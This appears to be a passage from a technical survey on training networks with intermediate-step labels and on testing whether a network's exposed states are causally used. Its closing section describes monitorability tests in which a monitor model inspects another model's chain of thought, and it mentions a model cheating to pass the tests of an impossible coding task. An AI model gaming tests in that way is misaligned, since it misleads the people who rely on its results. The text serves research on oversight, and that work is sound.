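| 1 | 0.9, from A | 0.2, from A | not reached |
| 2 | 0.5, from C | 0.2, from A | 1.3, from B |
| 3 | 0.5, from C | 0.2, from A | 0.9, from B |

The route to B is direct at first, then changes to the shorter one through C in round 2. This shortens the route to D one round later. The answer is the set of previous nodes in the last row, which gives A, C, B, D as the shortest route to D.

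Suppose that after round 2, the network's decoder gives B a distance of 0.6 and gives C an 80% probability of being B's previous node. The step loss for B is then $(0.6 - 0.5)^2 - \ln 0.8 = 0.01 + 0.22 = 0.23$. Training on answers alone would not penalize these errors as long as the last row was correct.

The step loss can also penalise a network for reaching the correct answer early. If all nodes can exchange information directly, a network could compute D's final distance of 0.9 by round 2. The label for that round is 1.3, so the loss adds 0.16 even though the distance is already correct. Step labels train the network to follow one particular method, and another may suit it better.

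### Imitating classical algorithms

In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained graph neural networks on steps like these. These networks keep a hidden state for every node and update it with messages from the node's neighbours. In the most successful version, each node took the largest value for each entry across its incoming messages, which is similar to taking the minimum in Bellman-Ford. Decoders predicted the distance, the previous node and whether the algorithm had finished. The same network also learned breadth-first search, a simpler algorithm that marks which nodes can be reached from the start.

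The training graphs had 20 nodes. The table shows how often the network's final choice of previous node was correct.

| Labels used in training | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers | 95.6% | 85.9% | 78.8% |
| Answers and Bellman-Ford steps | 78.3% | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| Answers and the steps of both algorithms | 96.8% | 93.9% | 88.8% |

Veličković and colleagues conclude that supervising the intermediate distances has a clear benefit. The middle row makes this less clear, because Bellman-Ford labels alone lowered accuracy on the two smaller sizes and helped only slightly on the largest. The large improvement came from adding the easier algorithm's labels.

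Step labels helped much more with Prim's algorithm, which connects all the nodes with the smallest total edge weight by adding one node at a time. On graphs of 100 nodes, a network trained on the steps got 90.0% of the connections right, compared with 23.6% for one trained only on the finished result. Yet it chose the correct next node only 41.4% of the time, so it learned something useful from the steps without following them closely.

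*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković et al., 2022) extended the approach to 30 algorithms from a standard textbook and called the step labels "hints". For insertion sort on the list 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the hints record the current order, the item to place next and the slot where it belongs. Different sorting algorithms give the same answers, so a network can learn a particular one only from the hints. At each step, the network receives its own predicted hints from the previous step as input. During training, the correct hint replaces the prediction half the time, so that early mistakes do not disrupt later steps.

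Generating the data for all 30 algorithms takes about an hour and produces 4.5 gigabytes. Most of the work is in designing the hints. Someone has to add recording code to each algorithm, merge loops that a parallel network can run in one step, and try to make each hint predictable from the previous one in a single exchange of messages.

Labels for the intermediate steps did not produce reliable algorithms. One network scored above 90% on nearly all tasks at the training size of 16 items but averaged 45.0% on inputs of 64 items. The best average at 64 items was 50.8%.

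### When the labels get in the way

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) asked whether a network needs hints. Networks trained without hints had usually lacked the part that decodes a hint and feeds it back. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept this part but let the network learn what to put there. They also removed information about each item's position when the answer doesn't depend on it. The table compares scores on inputs four times as large as the largest training inputs.

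| Task | Hints | No hints, standard | No hints, modified | Hint-ReLIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 77.3 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 68.5 | 90.7 | 95.2 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 76.8 |
| Prim's algorithm | 87.6 | 85.3 | 85.7 | 88.0 |
| Floyd-Warshall (all shortest paths) | 46.5 | 40.8 | 42.2 | 72.2 |

The modified network beat ordinary hint training on 14 of 18 tasks. This count slightly overstates its success, because four of the 14 are sorting algorithms, which are the same task for a network trained without hints. The standard network also did better without hints than with them on 12 tasks, so the changes to the architecture can't explain the whole result.

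For sorting, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova added a training signal that requires no record of the steps. Two lists with the same relative order, such as 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, 0.4, 0.5, should produce similar hidden states throughout, because any comparison-based sorting method treats them alike. This raised the score to 98.7. Designing the signal still requires knowing which inputs an algorithm should treat alike, which is harder to work out for many other tasks.

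Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also looked at why hints can hurt. When sorting 64 items, the network trained without hints reached almost all of its final answer in the first few steps, while the one trained with insertion sort hints made its changes more sequentially. The network trained with hints has separate decoders for hints and answers, and it had difficulty learning how the two relate. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova suggest that it may learn the hints as a separate task. If so, someone reading the hints would see an orderly sort that may have little to do with how the network reached its answer.

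The last column of the table shows that hints can still help. Hint-ReLIC, which Beatrice Bevilacqua and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses hints to teach the network which parts of the input don't matter at each step. When bubble sort compares two items, for example, changing any other item should make no difference to that step. Hint-ReLIC beat the networks without hints on most of the non-sorting tasks.

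Sometimes a network can't learn a task without step labels. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes small transformers that had to determine whether a list of edges contained a given edge. They failed when trained on answers alone. When every edge in the list was labelled as a match or not, they learned the task at all but one of the sizes tested. The labelled version also put the query before the list, which may have helped. Still, the network could clearly represent the look-up, so the problem was in learning it. The labels are easy to generate, since a program only has to compare two edges.

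Labels for intermediate steps are most useful when training on the answer alone gives the network too weak a signal to learn any working procedure, and when the network can carry out each labelled step in one of its own steps. They are more likely to hurt when the network could finish in fewer steps than the labels prescribe, or when it can only approximate the labelled steps and its errors accumulate.

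### Restricting the network to exact steps

Approximate imitation is less of a problem if the network can represent only valid states. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) describes a network that must assign every node and edge one of a fixed set of states after each step. Each node also receives a message from only one neighbour, instead of a weighted mixture of its neighbours' messages.

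The network keeps distances and other numbers outside its hidden state. It can use them to choose between neighbours, and it can select simple operations on them, such as adding one or passing a value along an edge. In the four-node example, the state of the edge between B and C would record that B's route comes from C, while B's distance of 0.5 would be a separate number.

After training with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes, the network made no errors on any of six problems, with graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. In breadth-first search on 1,600-node graphs, an earlier design got 98.5% of the nodes right but never got a whole graph right. Without the fixed states, the new network did no better than the earlier ones.

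The design also makes it possible to prove that the network is correct. Because the states and messages are limited in number, one can list every combination and check that the network moves to the right next state. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova did this by hand and checked how the network chooses between neighbours, which guarantees correctness for graphs of any size. The design also prevents leakage between steps, because a node has no spare numbers in which to carry undeclared information.

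Training takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, but it depends on the hints. Without hints, no network learning breadth-first search reached a perfect validation score. The best ones used their states to number the layers of nodes around the start, and failed when there were more layers than they could number. The restrictions also rule out some simple operations, such as averaging over all neighbours in a single step.

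*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that its architecture can learn a broad class of graph algorithms exactly. The network carries out small binary instructions, so one step of the original algorithm may take several network steps. Each network step is exact, but a person may have to combine many of them to recover a recognisable step. For algorithms that need a unique number for each node, the number of bits limits the size of the graph.

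### Training on a program's trace

Hints record the values of variables. An execution trace also records which procedure called which, and this was the kind of data that Evans and colleagues wanted to use in 2019. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained an LSTM on such traces. Their network, the NPI, has a library in which each program is a learned vector with a key for looking it up. At each step, the LSTM receives the current program's vector, its arguments and a view of the environment. It then predicts the next program to call, the arguments to pass, and whether the current program should end. The step loss is the sum of the three prediction errors:

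$$-\log P(\text{next program}) - \log P(\text{arguments}) - \log P(\text{end or continue}).$$

For addition, the environment is a scratch pad with four rows, two for the input numbers, one for carried digits and one for the result. To add 96 and 125, the program ADD first calls ADD1, which handles one column. Since 6 + 5 = 11, ADD1 writes a 1 in the result row and calls CARRY, which writes a 1 at the top of the next column. ADD then calls LSHIFT to move all four pointers one place to the left. The next column gives 9 + 2 + 1 = 12, and the last gives 1 + 1 = 2, for a result of 221.

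This trace contains 29 calls below ADD, each with labels for the program, its arguments and when to stop, while the answer provides only three digits. Reed and de Freitas report that the NPI needs fewer examples than an LSTM trained to map inputs directly to outputs, but this comparison favours the NPI because each of its examples contains many more labels. They also report that the NPI generalises better. After training on lists of up to 20 numbers, it could sort much longer ones.

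The library of subprograms also makes training more efficient. The length of a full bubble sort trace grows with the square of the list's length, but the network can learn each subprogram from its own short part of the trace. Training focused on the programs with the most errors. A single network learned 21 programs for addition, sorting and rotating 3D models of cars.

Someone must write each program and divide it into subprograms, and a computer can then generate any number of traces. For addition, the trained network does what the program could already do. There is more reason to train a network for the car task, because the network must decide from an image which way to turn the camera, and an ordinary program would need a separate vision system for that.

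The trace shows which programs the NPI called, but not how the LSTM's hidden state may have influenced those choices. Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, attribute failures on long inputs to this kind of state. In the original addition traces, ADD loops over the columns and keeps the same hidden state throughout, so the network could learn to rely on something irrelevant, such as how many columns it has already processed.

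Cai and colleagues kept the architecture almost the same but rewrote the training traces so that ADD calls itself after each column to add the remaining ones. The NPI resets its hidden state to zero at every call, so it starts each column with only the values at its pointers. A column contains two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which gives 200 combinations, plus the cases where one or both numbers have ended. If the network handles all these cases correctly, it can add numbers of any length.

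"Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion" applies recursive traces to addition, bubble sort, topological sort and quicksort. After training on very few examples, the recursive programs made no errors, and checking the base cases and the rules that reduce a problem to a smaller one proved that they generalise. Recursive traces are no harder to generate than non-recursive ones. However, someone has to know a recursive version of the algorithm, because the network doesn't find one by itself.

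Weaker labels can sometimes replace full traces. According to the 2018 survey *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis*, Neural Program Lattices performed about as well as the NPI while learning mostly from lists of elementary actions, without the calls that produced them. Such lists are much closer to what one could record by watching a person work. The survey also notes that full traces prevent a network from learning shortcuts that training on inputs and outputs alone would allow.

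### Neural computers, trained and built by hand

Two designs from 2026 expose their steps in a form close to an ordinary computer's. In *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, Silva (2026) trained a network to run instructions on a set of registers, the small stores where a processor keeps its current values. For each instruction, the network chooses one of eight operations, such as AND or ADD. A fixed part of the system then performs the operation and writes the result to the specified register.

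The network was trained on the correct operation and the contents of every register after each instruction. It reproduced the reference execution exactly on the main test, and a version with 8-bit numbers still chose the right operations in programs of 1,000 instructions. Without labels for the operations, the network's choices no longer formed a path a person could inspect.

The main test is easier than it sounds because the network's input includes the name of the correct operation, which the network mostly has to learn to pass on. Silva also tested the network on tasks that hide the operation and require the use of earlier information, and these showed clear limits.

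In *Modular Neural Computer*, Leon (2026) used no training. Each module is a small network whose weights were calculated by hand to perform one exact operation. A controller, also set by hand, activates one module at a time. An external memory holds all intermediate values, with one number per cell. When the system finds the minimum of a list, for example, one cell holds the smallest number so far and another holds the current position. Leon chose this approach partly because a trained Differentiable Neural Computer could find the minimum of short lists but became unreliable on much longer ones.

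| System | Set by hand | Learned | Step labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPI | Elementary actions and scratch pad | Which program to call, with which arguments, and when to stop | Full traces |
| Silva | Operations and register updates | Which operation to use | Operation and registers after every instruction |
| Leon | Everything | Nothing | None |

Leon's system is fully inspectable because it implements a known algorithm as a network. It shows that an architecture can hold readable states, but it can't help when nobody knows an algorithm for the task. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes nearly the opposite design. A trained interpreter updates a program's state one instruction at a time, but each instruction is a learned token. An observer can see where each step begins and ends, but would still have to work out what the step does.

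### A loss on every loop

In a looped language model trained on ordinary text, no one knows what the hidden state should represent after each loop. The easiest solution is to train the model to predict the next token from its hidden state after every loop. This requires no extra labels, because the text already contains the next token. The model can then stop looping early when a prediction is easy.

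Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, found that training with a loss at each loop leaves the length of the hidden state uncontrolled. Most language models normalise a vector to a standard length before decoding it. The vectors (3, 4) and (300, 400) therefore give the same prediction and the same loss, so the loss at that loop can't correct a vector that has become too long.

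The hidden state's length affects how far the next loop can turn it. In the models studied, each loop adds an update to the hidden state, $h_{k+1} = h_k + B(\text{norm}(h_k))$, and the update depends only on the state's direction. Both vectors point the same way, so they receive the same update. If the update has a length of 1 and is at right angles to them, it turns the shorter vector by about 11 degrees and the longer one by about 0.1 degrees. As the state grows, each additional loop changes the prediction less.

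The table shows the effect in models with 44 million parameters, all trained with a loss on each of four loops. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Decoding during training | Final length of hidden state | Perplexity after 1 loop | Perplexity after 4 loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normalised | 39,207 | 5.58 | 5.59 |
| Not normalised | 44 | 5.14 | 4.94 |
| Normalised, with a penalty on length | 17 | 5.22 | 5.00 |

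Three more loops did not help the first model. Supervising every loop made the length grow more than supervising only the last loop, which led to a length of 5,674. The penalty that fixes the problem takes one line of code and very little computation.

Sharma and Vu had removed the normalisation between loops that some models, including Ouro, use to prevent this growth. In Ouro's published 1.4-billion-parameter model, they confirmed that scaling the final hidden state up or down tenfold hardly affected the loss, but they did not show the same growth. The problem may therefore be rare in well-designed looped models, but its cause is more general. A loss on decoded values can't directly control anything the decoder ignores.

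Giving every loop the same target does not train each one to represent a different step. For example, training the second loop to represent "Mary has the ball" and the third to represent "garden" requires a different label for each step.

### Labels for latent reasoning steps

Written solutions can provide such labels for models that reason in latent vectors. Coconut and CODI already use written solutions in training, but neither specifies which vector should contain which step. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu et al., 2025) found that training can collapse without this guidance. When a Coconut model used five latent steps instead of four, its accuracy fell to 12.5%. The latent vectors had become almost identical and had lost nearly all information about whether to add, subtract or multiply.

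Their method, SIM-CoT, adds a second language model during training. It receives one latent vector $z_k$ and must write the corresponding step, such as "12 × 3 = 36". The loss is

$$L = \lambda_{\text{step}} \sum_k \Big(-\sum_t \log p(y_{k,t} \mid z_k,\, y_{k,<t})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, L_{\text{ans}},$$

where $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of step $k$ and $y_{k,<t}$ are the tokens before it. The second model isn't needed to answer questions, so the finished system runs as fast as before. It can, however, translate the latent vectors into text for someone who wants to inspect them.

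The table gives accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Latent steps | With SIM-CoT | Written steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 1B, Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 1B, CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3B, CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 8B, CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

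Step labels help in every row, and training stayed stable with eight latent steps. Coconut, which started with the weaker supervision, gains the most. On the two largest models, written reasoning is still about eight or nine points ahead.

The translations may include results that the latent vector does not contain. During training, the second model sees the correct earlier tokens of a step when it predicts the next one. Once it has "12 × 3 =", it can work out 36 without using the latent vector. The loss therefore pushes the vector to identify the calculation, but not necessarily to contain the result. The decoder that Liu trained on bAbI stories had a similar problem, since it could do the tracking by itself.

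*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) makes it harder for the decoder to do this. Its model, LOTUS, has a grid of latent positions that a looped transformer updates in parallel. After the last loop, each position is trained to predict one token of the written solution through the model's own output layer. The position for "36" should therefore give 36 a high probability, and the logit lens should be able to read it. The model still generates its answer from the hidden vectors rather than the decoded tokens, so other information in those vectors can affect the answer.

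Anyone who already trains Coconut or CODI has the extra labels, because all these methods need worked solutions. The solutions are expensive to produce. Wei and colleagues used a set of 385,000 problems, which other researchers had made by expanding a smaller set with GPT-4 and reducing each solution to a list of calculations. SIM-CoT also has to run a second model as large as the first during training. Using a larger second model slightly reduced accuracy.

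Solutions with written intermediate steps are rare outside mathematics and programming. Liang and colleagues trained looped models on final answers alone, and the models sometimes developed readable steps anyway. In the arithmetic task with a modulus of 50, a loss on the intermediate steps might even have made learning harder, because it would have trained the models to represent values they did not need.

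## Testing whether the exposed state is the one the network uses

Training on step labels can make a state readable without making the network use it. *CALR* (2026) describes a model that learned from labels to produce latent codes before its answer. Deleting the codes lowered its accuracy only from about 53% to 51%. Keeping the codes but hiding the question from the part of the model that writes the answer lowered accuracy to 1%, so the model was answering from the question rather than the codes.

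Five tests can catch such failures in all three families of network. The table lists them in a sensible order. Replacing a state comes first because it needs no labels, and there is less reason to study a state the network doesn't need.

| Test | Recurrent or latent-reasoning network | External memory | Modules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the state | Replace the hidden state or latent vector | Replace what the network read | Replace one module's output |
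| Probe with a control | Predict the fact from the state | Predict the fact from a slot | Compare the output with the correct one |
| Swap between inputs | Exchange the numbers that hold the fact | Exchange the contents of a slot | Exchange a module's outputs for two questions |
| Look for a second route | Keep the state, change the earlier input | Keep what the network read, change the rest of the story | Keep the output, change the image |
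| Question an observer | Show the decoded state | Show the weights and entries | Show the layout and outputs |

### Replace the state with something else

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the simplest version of this test by closing the latent block early. A researcher can also keep the step and change its content, but the result depends heavily on the replacement content.

*Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Switch, an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons mostly in text but can enter a block of latent steps like Coconut's. The study reran mathematics problems that Switch had solved using a latent block, this time with the latent states altered or skipped. Replacing the states with zeros lowered accuracy by 66.7 percentage points, skipping them lowered it by 19.0, and replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it by only 9.5.

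Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent step performs "problem-specific, causally important computation". They argue that if any disturbance could break the model, the random vectors would have done more damage. That is true, but a random vector contains nothing about the problem, and the model still got 90.5% of the answers right. Losing problem-specific content therefore can't explain most of the 66.7-point drop. Zeros more likely disrupt the model because it never receives them in normal use. Yang and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest that a random vector of the right length "preserves local geometry".

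Even the 9.5 points may overstate how much the content matters. The test included only problems that the model had already solved, so any change could only lower the score. The percentages match 7, 19 and 17 right answers out of 21 (or a multiple of these), so the effect of the random vectors may be a difference of only two problems. On the unrestricted test, the model got 72% right with random vectors, and the main checkpoint of this training run normally gets 72.6%. Switch also writes more than 1,700 tokens of ordinary text per problem, which could make up for a lost latent step.

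Two useful controls replace the state with its average over many inputs or with the state from a different input. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), both remove the information that varies between inputs and keep what is constant. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, used averages on a CODI model that solves logic puzzles. Lu, Li and Bian (2026), in *Reasoning or Just Prompting?*, used both controls to test LatentChem, a latent-reasoning model for chemistry, on describing molecules.

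| Replacement | Switch: right answers kept | CODI: answers unchanged | LatentChem: share of normal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | 33.3% | 63.1% | about 52% |
| Random vectors of similar size | 90.5% | 98.6% | about 100% |
| Average state | not reported | 99.6% | about 100% |
| State from another molecule | not applicable | not applicable | about 98% |
| No latent steps | 81.0% | not reported | 39% |

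In all three models, replacing the vectors with zeros does much more damage than replacing them with vectors of a normal size but the wrong content. LatentChem performs poorly without something in the latent positions, but it hardly matters which molecule the vectors came from. Lu and colleagues found that much of the drop in score after removing the vectors came from shorter final answers. Without the vectors, the model wrote numbered steps and then a final answer of about 17 words, compared with about 123 normally. Its total output was almost as long as before, but the score counts only the final answer. The vectors seem to work like a fixed instruction to answer directly.

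Models that reason about images with latent vectors behave similarly. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tested four designs, and each kept roughly the same accuracy under at least one uninformative replacement for its latent vectors, which shows that the original content wasn't necessary for that accuracy. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), noise made little difference, but values close to zero made one model repeat itself.

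Latent states affect a model's answers more on some tasks than on others. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of the same arithmetic problems. As training went on, noise in the latent states affected the answer less when the model had to choose between two options, but more when it had to produce the number itself. A result from a multiple-choice test therefore may not hold for open-ended questions.

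The choice of replacement values matters most when a researcher replaces nearly all of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the parts of a transformer thought to produce a prediction and replaced the rest. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were values from other inputs. When the paper instead replaced only the parts thought to produce the prediction, the results for different replacements were within seven points of each other.

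If replacing the state's content doesn't change the answer, the network can answer without that content. It may still normally use it, since there may be a copy elsewhere. In a classic recurrent network, replacing the whole hidden state is uninformative because that state holds all the network's information about the input, so the test has to target the part thought to hold the fact in question.

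### Probe for the fact, and give the probe a control task

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the same 45 labels and kept it wherever it appeared. The vectors can't contain these random labels, so a probe can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its label. They call the part-of-speech accuracy minus the control accuracy selectivity.

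| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is barely more accurate than the linear one, and it can memorise almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

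*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label never changes, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label. Selectivity therefore checks the probe but can't measure how much information a state contains. The control also has to match whatever the probe might rely on, which in a chain of reasoning steps may be a state's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for position. One gives all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat the second control, so they had learned more than position.

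Even a selective probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. A probe still recovered tense from one LSTM's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on mixed tenses (chance was 50%). Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. With randomly initialised ones, the two accuracies fell to about 63% and 64%.

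Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings in an artificial task that depended only on the first letter. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in networks with smaller hidden states. A large state can hold information that the network doesn't use, which makes a successful probe less informative. Ravichander and colleagues think a failed probe can be more meaningful than a successful one.

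Probe results from looped models need similar caution. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) probed a looped model for answers it could not yet give correctly. On questions in English-like sentences, the probe picked the right answer out of 40 in 5.6% of cases, compared with 2.5% for an untrained model and 4.8% for a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer. On symbolic questions, the probe reached 10.2%, compared with 4.6% for both the untrained model and the frequency baseline. Some information about the answer is present, but Lam-Muir warns that "accessibility is not use" and calls for interventions as the next step.

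### Swap the state and predict the new answer

A swap tests a precise claim about what a state means. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal definition of this method, the interchange intervention. Run the network on one input, but set the chosen state to the value it would have on another. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates it with addition. A network that computes (4 + 2) + 8 should give 14. If we replace its state for 4 + 2 with the state for 3 + 9 from the other input, which the example sets to 11, the predicted answer is 19. (The printed example has a slip, since 3 + 9 is 12, and the correct prediction is 20.)

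Suppose that, for Mary's story, a probe has found a few numbers in a recurrent network's hidden state that seem to record who holds the ball. After the network has read the last sentence, we copy these numbers from its state for a donor story into its state for a recipient story, then ask where the ball is. Copying the whole state wouldn't show whether the network uses these particular numbers, because it would continue with the donor's story. The results in this table are invented.

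| Recipient: holder and rooms | Answer before | Donor: holder and ball's room | Predicted answer | Answer after swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary; Mary in garden, John in kitchen | garden | John; bathroom | kitchen | kitchen |
| Mary; Mary in office, John in garden | office | John; hallway | garden | garden |
| John; Mary in kitchen, John in bathroom | bathroom | Mary; office | kitchen | bathroom |
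| John; Mary in hallway, John in office | office | Mary; garden | hallway | hallway |
| Mary; Mary in bedroom, John in kitchen | bedroom | John; bathroom | kitchen | bathroom |
| Mary; Mary in garden, John in kitchen | garden | Mary; office | garden | garden |

The holder changes in the first five rows, and the network gives the predicted answer in three of them, a success rate of 60%. The last row checks that copying does no harm when the holder stays the same. Including that row would raise the rate to 4/6, or 67%, and would give a network that ignored the numbers a score of 1/6.

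The two failures suggest different problems. In the third row, the answer did not change, so the network may keep the holder or the ball's location somewhere else. In the fifth, the network gave the donor's answer, which suggests that the copied numbers encode the ball's room. Counting every changed answer as a success would have hidden the second failure and given a success rate of 80%.

A real test needs far more pairs, since three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. It also needs a baseline, because a disrupted network might output the other person's room by chance. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes two good controls: replacing a state with itself and replacing it with one from an unrelated image.

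Predicting the exact answer is a much stricter test than predicting only that the answer will change. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports 384 swaps in a model that answers questions about images. Thirteen answers changed, but none of the 384 matched the prediction, so the swaps gave no support to the proposed meaning of the exposed state.

Swaps and similar interventions can also show when a network uses a state. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a small CODI model to repeatedly multiply and add 1, again with a modulus of 50. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, the middle value is 13 and the answer is 16. They could read the middle value with the logit lens at all six latent steps. They then changed the second input and restored one state at a time from the original run. Restoring the state at the opening marker could bring accuracy back to 100%. Restoring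 the first latent step brought it back to about 80%, and restoring the second could bring it back to about 70%. Restoring any later step had no effect, even though the middle value was still readable there.

A failed swap doesn't prove that the fact is absent, because the researcher may have assumed the wrong encoding. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat a list of symbols. They first assumed that each position in the list had its own set of directions in the hidden state. Swaps based on this assumption always worked in networks with 1,024 units and never in those with 48.

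The small networks stored the symbol at each position at a different scale, much as the number 352 stores its digits as hundreds, tens and ones. No direction belongs to one position alone, but a researcher can still replace a symbol by subtracting its vector at the right scale and adding the new symbol's vector. This edit worked 83% of the time in the networks with 48 units.

### Look for a second route

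If the network gets a fact only from the exposed state, changing that fact in the input while holding the state fixed should not change the answer. In Mary's story, we could change the first sentence to "John picked up the ball" but keep the numbers that record Mary as the holder. The answer should still be "garden". If it changes to "kitchen", the network is also getting information about the holder from outside the state.

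The declared meaning of the exposed state determines which changes count as violations. Moving Mary to the office should change the answer, because the holder's identity doesn't include her location, but changing John's location should not. When Liang and Pan changed the last input to their model, restoring the latent steps never recovered the right answer, but restoring the state at the answer position could recover it every time. The last input therefore reaches the answer directly. This is consistent with the claim that the latent steps hold only the middle value, but it would violate a claim that they contain the whole calculation.

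Researchers can also block a path they suspect the network uses. When Liang and Pan stopped the answer position from attending to the latent steps and their two markers, accuracy fell to 3.8%. The intermediate value apparently has no other useful way to reach the answer.

In LatentChem, by contrast, the model still has its own molecule as input after a swap. On molecule-improvement tasks, none of the 600 outputs generated after a swap reproduced the donor's molecule. Lu and colleagues can't tell whether the model ignores the information in its latent vectors or gets the same information from elsewhere. Jin and colleagues similarly found that swapping states between a puzzle and an edited version of it rarely changed the answer, but their model also still had its own question as input.

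A design can close such routes by forcing information through the state. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) compares models that follow chains of links. For each problem, the researchers made a near copy with two links swapped, then transplanted a latent state from one to the other. The transplants redirected answers in a clear pattern when the model's latent vectors formed a bottleneck, and in a less clear pattern when they did not.

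The equivalent test for memory networks is to hold the retrieved vectors fixed and change the rest of the story. This is especially useful when an LSTM controls the memory, since it can store facts in its own state. The test would also reveal leakage in modular networks, such as a "count" module that ignores the map from "find".

Holding a state fixed while changing the input can create combinations that the network never saw in training, so the answer may change only because the combination is unfamiliar. Comparing the result with the effect of irrelevant changes of similar size helps check for this. If the answer stays the same, that result covers only the changes tested.

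### Question an observer about the computation

Someone who inspects a network usually wants to answer a particular question, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built tests for this. They give a monitor, usually another language model, some record of a model's work and ask it about the model's behaviour. Their experiments use the chain of thought and the model's actions, but the method also works with internal states. They use three kinds of test:

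- Intervention tests add something to the input, such as a hint, and ask whether it influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few known solutions and ask whether the record shows one of them. For a physics problem about a muon's speed, experts listed three acceptable routes.
- Outcome-property tests ask about a fact that researchers can establish independently. If a model passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.

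The score is the share of positive cases the monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. Detecting 80% and clearing 90% gives 0.72. A monitor that always answers "yes" scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

Intervention tests need an adjustment because a model may choose the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose a model picks it 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that detects an influence in 71% of them receives the maximum detection score. In Guan and colleagues' example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the true share is 80/85, or 94%. The adjusted score can therefore be too high, and choosing questions where the model rarely picks the hinted answer without the hint reduces the error.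 *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that one generally can't identify which individual answers the hint caused.

To test an exposed state, an engineer can run the monitor with only the input and answer, then again with the decoded state added. The improvement measures what the state contributes. Guan and colleagues make a similar comparison and find that monitors do much better with the chain of thought than with actions and final answers alone. A third run with a state from another input would show whether the monitor is reading the state, since a capable monitor might instead work out who has the ball from the story, as Liu's decoder did.

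A good score doesn't require a complete record. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A monitor that can supply this fact can still follow the work. A bad score can mean that the information is missing or that this monitor can't interpret it, so it is worth trying a second monitor before attributing the score to the architecture.

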